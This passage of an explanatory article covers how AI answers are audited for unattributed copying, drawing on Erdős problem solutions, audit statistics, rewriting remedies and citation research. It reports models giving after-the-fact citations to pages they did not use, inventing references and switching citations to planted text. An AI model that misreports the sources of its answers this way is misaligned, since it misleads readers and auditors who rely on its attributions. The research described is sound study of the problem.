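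In January 2026 Neel Somani got a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro that the answer is yes. The proof used ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with long-run averages. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao called the proof "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem.

A user of Bloom's site called KoishiChan soon found that the answer followed from two older results:

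1. A theorem by C. A. Rogers establishes that, for any finite list, the most integers survive when every remainder is zero. For example, crossing out multiples of 2 and multiples of 4 leaves half the integers, because the multiples of 4 have already gone. Crossing out multiples of 2 and the numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 leaves only a quarter.
2. A theorem that Harold Davenport and Erdős published in 1936 implies that, when every remainder is zero, the surviving share falls towards nothing as you work through the list.

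The zero remainders are the worst case, so once their surviving share is below 1%, it is below 1% for every other choice too.

Rogers's theorem appeared in a 1966 book, which described it as unpublished, and few mathematicians knew of it. Erdős seems to have been unaware of it or forgotten it when he posed the problem in 1980.

Somani's case differs from Problem 397 because the arguments can be compared. Tao judged GPT-5.2 Pro's proof "rather different" from the one in the literature, so there is no good reason to think the model recalled the older proof. Its proof appears to be new, although the result could easily have been derived from published work. Some other source may have influenced the model, but nobody has identified one.

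Problem 281 also shows why a verdict should treat the result and the argument separately. Feng and colleagues list it among AI results that turned out to be redundant, but also include it in their table of novel AI solutions. Both entries are defensible because the problem had already been solved, while the claim that the AI's argument was new has held up.

### Solutions that experts judged original

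In January 2026 Tao described a trade-off between how much of the work AI did and how novel the result was. The solutions AI produced entirely by itself were short and mostly used standard techniques, and for many of them people later found a very similar result in the literature.

Problem 728, about when certain products of factorials divide one another, fitted this pattern. Barreto and Liam Price obtained the solution from GPT-5.2 Pro. KoishiChan searched the literature, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) includes a section on related work and provenance. Nobody found an earlier solution, but Tao reports that Carl Pomerance then wrote a note showing that methods from one of his own earlier papers also solve the problem. Barreto, who is also a co-author of the DeepMind study, stresses that the AI's argument closely follows earlier human work, so the method needed a citation even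 though the result was new.

The pattern had weakened by spring. Price, who has no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a single prompt about Problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that leading mathematicians had tried and failed to solve it. Price, Barreto, Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman and others then developed the model's idea in a paper. They concluded that earlier researchers seemed to have overlooked the method since Erdős first worked on such sets in 1935. This is better evidence of novelty than a failed web search, because experts had been looking for a solution and didn't recognize the approach.

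Sawhney and Sellke, who had found the lost solutions in October, were also more careful about earlier work in a paper they wrote with colleagues at OpenAI that April (Alexeev, Putterman et al., 2026). They present an internal model's answers to five of Erdős's questions and summarize the previous literature on each. They describe one proof as a short deduction from another mathematician's theorem and note where someone had already proved an easier version.

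The most important result came on May 20, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture, from 1946, concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. Quanta Magazine quotes one of them, Tim Gowers, as saying he would have recommended the proof to a leading journal "without any hesitation". An overlooked earlier solution is very unlikely, because the problem was famous and most mathematicians believed the conjecture was true, so a published counterexample would have caused a sensation. Within days, other people used related techniques to solve further problems, which suggests that the ideas weren't already in common use.

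Three of the ten results that OpenAI released from its Astra model in August also answered Erdős problems. A paper can present an original result and still omit credit due to others, which was the complaint described earlier about both the unit distance paper and Astra's result on packing balls.

### Why checking novelty took longest

For Feng and colleagues, the longest and most arduous step was finding out whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the intended question. They had expected checking the proofs to be the hard part. The experts found searching for earlier solutions the most difficult task.

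| Problem | Where the earlier work was |
|---|---|
| 281 | Two theorems, one of them in a little-known part of a 1966 book |
| 333 | A paper by Erdős himself |
| 397 | A forum for olympiad problems |
| 659 | A 2014 blog post that left out one case |
| 935 | A comment under a different problem on the same website |
| 1089 | A passing remark in a 1981 paper |

Searching for the problem's number or for Erdős's wording would have missed most of these. It helps to try several vocabularies and to look for more general theorems that would imply the result. It also helps to ask specialists and to publish the solution with a request for earlier references, since two of the team's reductions came after they had shown the work to outsiders.

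Checking a proof in Lean doesn't help with any of this. Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises, so a copied proof passes as easily as an original one. It also doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the question Erdős meant to ask. Lean can even make the search harder, because people can't recognize an argument as someone else's if they can't follow it. According to Physics World, the mathematician David Bessis argues that people can't always follow the proofs Lean verifies.

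Feng and colleagues describe their count of new solutions as an upper bound. They think it plausible that people found all of the remaining AI solutions years ago but never published them because they didn't seem important enough. Anyone claiming that a result is new should therefore report when and where they searched for earlier solutions.

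## Reaching a verdict and correcting the answer

The DeepMind team needed specialists to trace 13 solutions, and nobody can give that much attention to every answer a chatbot produces. A large audit has to start with quick tests that pick out the answers worth a closer look.

### A two-stage audit

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a company audits 100,000 answers, of which 100 contain substantial unattributed reproduction. It first runs a style screen that flags passages unlike the model's usual prose, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It then searches for sources of the flagged answers, using a matching test with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

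| Stage | Reproduced answers remaining | Original answers remaining | Share that are reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| After the style screen | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| After source matching | About 86 | About 5 | 94% |

Anyone who acted on the style screen alone would be wrong more than 98% of the time. The matching test is much more accurate. If the company ran it on all 100,000 answers, it would find 95 of the reproduced ones and wrongly flag about 100 others. Screening for style first misses nine or ten more reproduced answers, but it prevents about 95 false flags and cuts the number of searches by a factor of 20.

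The last row assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently, which may well be false. An original answer that includes a standard legal clause could fail both tests, because the clause doesn't sound like a chatbot and appears on thousands of web pages. If the style screen flags 60, instead of five, of the 100 original answers that the matching test gets wrong, only 59% of the final flags are correct. If it flags all 100, only 46% are.

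Overlap among the missed cases has less effect on the total. Between 85 and 90 of the 100 reproduced answers will pass through both stages, regardless of how many misses the two tests share. But if both tests miss the same thorough paraphrases, the audit will find almost none of that kind of reproduction, and this gap won't be visible in the total.

To check whether the two tests tend to raise false alarms on the same answers, the company can run the matching test on 5,000 answers that it knows are original but that the style screen flagged. If the tests' errors are independent, about five should match.

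A sensitivity of 95% is also an optimistic assumption, because the collection would have to contain nearly every source. If half the sources are missing, the audit finds about 43 cases.

### Four verdicts

Somebody then has to read the remaining answers beside their suspected sources. The result should be one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Evidence needed | Wording it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Source found and copied | An earlier source, no credit, and a match too long or distinctive to be a coincidence or to come from the prompt | "This passage reproduces X without credit." |
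| Source found, but independent work plausible | An earlier source with the same result or argument, reached by steps that a competent writer might choose unaided | "This argument appears in X. We can't tell whether the model reproduced it." |
| Style anomaly only | A passage that differs from the model's normal prose by more than a threshold set on original answers | "The style of this passage is unusual. We have found no source." |
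| No evidence | A record of where and when the examiner searched | "We searched these collections on this date and found no earlier source." |

None of these sentences explains how the text got into the answer. The examiner needs further evidence, such as repeated trials with search switched off or a log of opened pages, to add that the model recalled the text from its weights or copied it from a web page. The first verdict alone doesn't establish dishonesty either, because a copy may not mislead anyone.

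GPT-5's version of Noga Alon's proof belongs under the second verdict, and it still needs correcting. A mathematician who finds a result alone and later learns that Alon published it first will cite Alon. The model's answer should cite him too, so the examiner can add the citation without determining where the model got the argument. The correction could read: "Noga Alon gave this argument in *Graph-codes* (2023). The model may not have derived it independently." If someone has already published the model's answer, the correction has to appear where readers of that answer will see it.

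The wording for a style anomaly is cautious because, in the audit above, 55 original answers had one for every reproduced answer that did.

### What each remedy does for the reader

A company can also change its system to produce fewer such answers. The usual remedies come from copyright disputes, and their effects on honesty vary widely.

| Remedy | What happens to the copied words | What the reader learns about the source |
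|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | They disappear | Nothing, unless the refusal names it |
| Block the matching span | The model substitutes other words | Nothing |
| Rewrite the span | They disappear, but the content stays | Nothing, and the source is harder to find |
| Quote with a citation | They stay, in quotation marks | Who wrote them and where to check |
| Train the model to attribute | They may stay or change | A source, which may be wrong |

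A refusal doesn't give a false impression of authorship, but it is often unhelpful. In *finishReason*, a post on Google's developer forum, the maker of a legal assistant complains that Gemini's recitation check keeps cutting off analyses of contracts and court reports that users uploaded themselves. The users saw only a generic error.

Blocking leaves the reader with an answer that looks original but may be a near-copy. GitHub at first offered only blocking for its Copilot assistant, then acknowledged in *Preview* (2022) that blocking "doesn't address all use cases". It then added the source links described earlier. For suggestions that appear as a programmer types, however, GitHub records the source only once the programmer accepts the suggestion, and it doesn't check suggestions that the programmer has altered.

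When the source is known, the most honest correction is to quote the text and cite it, though a long quotation may still need permission. A borrowed argument restated in new words needs a citation but no quotation marks.

### BloomScrub

The most developed system for rewriting copied text is BloomScrub, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, designed to keep long quotations from copyrighted works out of a model's answers. It processes a finished answer in four steps:

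1. A Bloom filter, loaded with every run of 25 characters in the protected texts, checks the answer for matches. The program joins overlapping matches into longer quotations.
2. If the longest quotation is below a chosen limit, the user receives the answer.
3. Otherwise, a language model receives the answer and a list of the quotations, with an instruction to rewrite the paragraph so that it doesn't contain them.
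4. The program checks the new version and repeats the rewriting if necessary, up to a maximum number of times. If a long quotation still remains, the system can refuse to answer.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 28,000 *New York Times* articles, then prompted it to continue an article from the first 200 tokens.

| Protection | Answers with a quotation over 50 characters | Over 100 characters |
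|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 20.0% |
| An instruction not to copy | 63.7% | 20.0% |
| Blocking n-grams during generation | 33.4% | 0.7% |
| BloomScrub, without refusals | 10.9% | 0.0% |

Allowing refusals reduced both of BloomScrub's figures to zero, though the answers became somewhat less relevant on average. Giving the rewriting model the list of quotations helped. Without it, 16.8% of answers still had a quotation over 50 characters. About 27% of the quotations that survived contained a long name that can't be reworded, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints". The system also kept the facts, as scores on questions about the articles' contents only went from 47.9% to 47.8%.

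That is an impressive result for copyright, and keeping the facts while changing the words is exactly what the law rewards. For honesty it can make matters worse. One sample answer continues a CNN report about giving a vaccine to boys. After rewriting, its longest match with the protected texts is 30 characters. It credits its figures to a Merck researcher and to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a reporter would, and never mentions CNN. (The prompt was the opening of CNN's own report, so BloomScrub didn't remove a credit here. It just had no reason to add one.)

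Rewriting also removes evidence that an examiner relies on, because it breaks up long matches and replaces the author's style with the rewriting model's. Suppose it lowered the style screen's sensitivity to 30% and the matching test's to 10%. The audit above would then find three of the 100 reproduced answers, along with the same five false positives. The company's copyright risk would have fallen, but readers would be no better informed and outsiders would find the reproduction much harder to detect.

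The design could avoid this. When BloomScrub detects a quotation, it has found a passage that needs a credit. A Bloom filter can't identify the source document, but a suffix array can, and Zhang and colleagues mention that one could be used instead. The instruction in step 3 could then be to name the source as well as reword the passage. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have solved the wider problem, and they leave paraphrased copying to future work.

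Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, move the rewriting into training. They collected passages that a model had memorized, had another model paraphrase them, and trained the first model to prefer the paraphrases. The share of book passages in their test that Llama 3.1 8B closely continued fell from 15.6% to 1.6%, but its ability to quote well-known books and poems on request also fell, from 26.5% to 1.5%. A version with a switch for copying in the system prompt did better on a chat model, Tulu 3 8B. The model could still quote about as well as before when copying was allowed, and its close continuations of web text fell from 19.9% to 7.6% when copying was forbidden. The switch is the better design because it leaves the model able to quote passages with attribution.

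Before BloomScrub, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach in *Verifiable by Design*, training models to quote Wikipedia more so that readers could check the wording against a trusted source. For Llama 2 7B's chat version, this raised the share of 25-character runs that matched Wikipedia from 34.9% to 54.5%. But the sample answer, about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, doesn't use quotation marks or mention Wikipedia. Unless the display marks the quoted words, this method increases unattributed reproduction.

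### Citing what a model learned in training

Ideally, a model would credit the sources of what it recalls from its weights as well as the pages it has just opened, but this is hard. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 test in which people and models read an excerpt from a paper and had to identify the work it cited. Human experts succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 4% to 18% for leading models and 35% for models with search tools.

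In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to teach the skill directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B further on a collection of documents in two ways. In the simpler one, they added each document's title at its end and hoped the model would connect the title to the text. In the other, they also generated questions and answers that linked titles to facts in both directions. The table shows the share of the model's citations that were correct.

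| Source of the questions | Titles added | Titles and facts linked | GPT-4.1, without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | Not reported |

The training clearly works, but about two citations in three were still wrong. The true error rate may be a little lower, because in the last two rows a citation counted as correct only if it matched the one expected document. The trained models also had an advantage over GPT-4.1, because they could choose only from a list of real titles. Still, it is striking that GPT-4.1's answers on scientific papers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy while it cited no correct sources.

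Recognizing a text was much easier than crediting it as the source of an answer. A model trained on the invented documents could name the right document 95.2% of the time when given the document's full text, but 54.2% of the time when given a question and the model's own answer.

Other researchers help an auditor find an answer's source without changing the answer. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) used language models to help write 3,537 fake encyclopedia articles, trained nine open models on the articles and asked those models questions about them. They then ranked the articles by how likely each was to be the source of an answer. The best standard search method put a correct article in its top ten 37.3% of the time, and their own method did so 52.2% of the time. Their method was trained partly on decoy articles that covered the same topic but lacked the crucial fact,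 so it learned to use more than topic similarity. An auditor checking the top ten would still miss the source nearly half the time, even in a collection that is tiny compared with the web.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built attribution into their model, Steerling-8B, from the start. It can retrieve training text similar to any part of its output, and it scores within about 10% of comparable open models on standard benchmarks. The retrieved text is a good lead for an examiner, but the model may have learned the content elsewhere.

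### Invented and after-the-fact citations

Models seldom give references unless asked. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, put academic questions to ten commercial models and found no formal citations in any of the 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't request them. When the prompts did, the share of references that matched no real publication ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Those shares are slightly too high, since eight of 75 references counted as invented turned out to exist. The models were also small or old and answered without web search, so a current model with web search should do better. When three or more models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time, though a real paper can still be the wrong one to credit.

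A real, relevant citation can also mislead. If a model answers from memory and then cites a page that happens to support the answer, the reader will think the answer came from that page. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this kind of citation post-rationalization, and gives the example of a model that has memorized the capital of Germany and cites whichever document confirms it.

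Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory instead of from the pages they retrieve. They changed a fact, usually a date, in the retrieved pages and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original fact was presumably answering from memory. Across six open models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify. In the four larger models, at least 89% of the claims from memory still carried a citation. Software that checks whether a page supports a claim, the standard test of a citation, did no better than chance at identifying the claims from memory.

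The rates depend on the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the new date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. A model may reject a date because it is absurd, so the lower figure is probably closer to ordinary behaviour.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words of a model's answer into a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited. On questions based on Wikipedia, Qwen2.5-7B then switched its citation to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of its claims. In one case, it correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker but switched its citation from an article about Ledger to the plot of a Batman cartoon. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers were no more reliable.

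These results complicate the use of search logs. A log can show that a model opened a page before answering, but not that the answer came from that page. The examiner still has to compare the answer with the page and look for shared details that appear nowhere else.

### Who can run which check

The people with the most reason to check an answer usually have the least access.

| Check | Developer | Outside auditor | User |
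|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web and the literature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat the question or alter the problem | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the model is available |
| Compare the style with the model's other answers | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some effort |
| Read the full search log and reasoning trace | Yes | If the developer agrees | Usually only a summary |
| Measure the probability of a suspected passage | Yes | For open models, or if the developer agrees | For open models |
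| Search the training data | Yes | If the data are public or the developer agrees | If the data are public |
| Measure the base rate in real conversations | Yes | If the developer agrees or a court orders it | No |

OLMo is an exception because anyone can search its training data with the tool that Liu and colleagues built. For most other models, membership inference is unlikely to show whether a text was in the training data. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026), individual methods ranked a training text above an unseen one 48% to 53% of the time, and a combination of methods never exceeded 58%. Guessing would score 50%.

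Outsiders may not know how a model is instructed to cite sources. The software developer Simon Willison says the system prompt Anthropic publishes for Claude leaves out its guidelines on web search and citation, though his evidence is Claude's own output.

Because of this imbalance, a developer that advertises a discovery should run the checks in the lower half of the table and publish the results. Users can't run those checks, but they can search the literature before taking credit for a model's answer, as Mossel recommends. He also suggests keeping scientific papers out of commercial models until the models cite sources reliably, or delaying the public release of new papers. A delay would make human readers wait too, and it wouldn't affect papers already used to train models.
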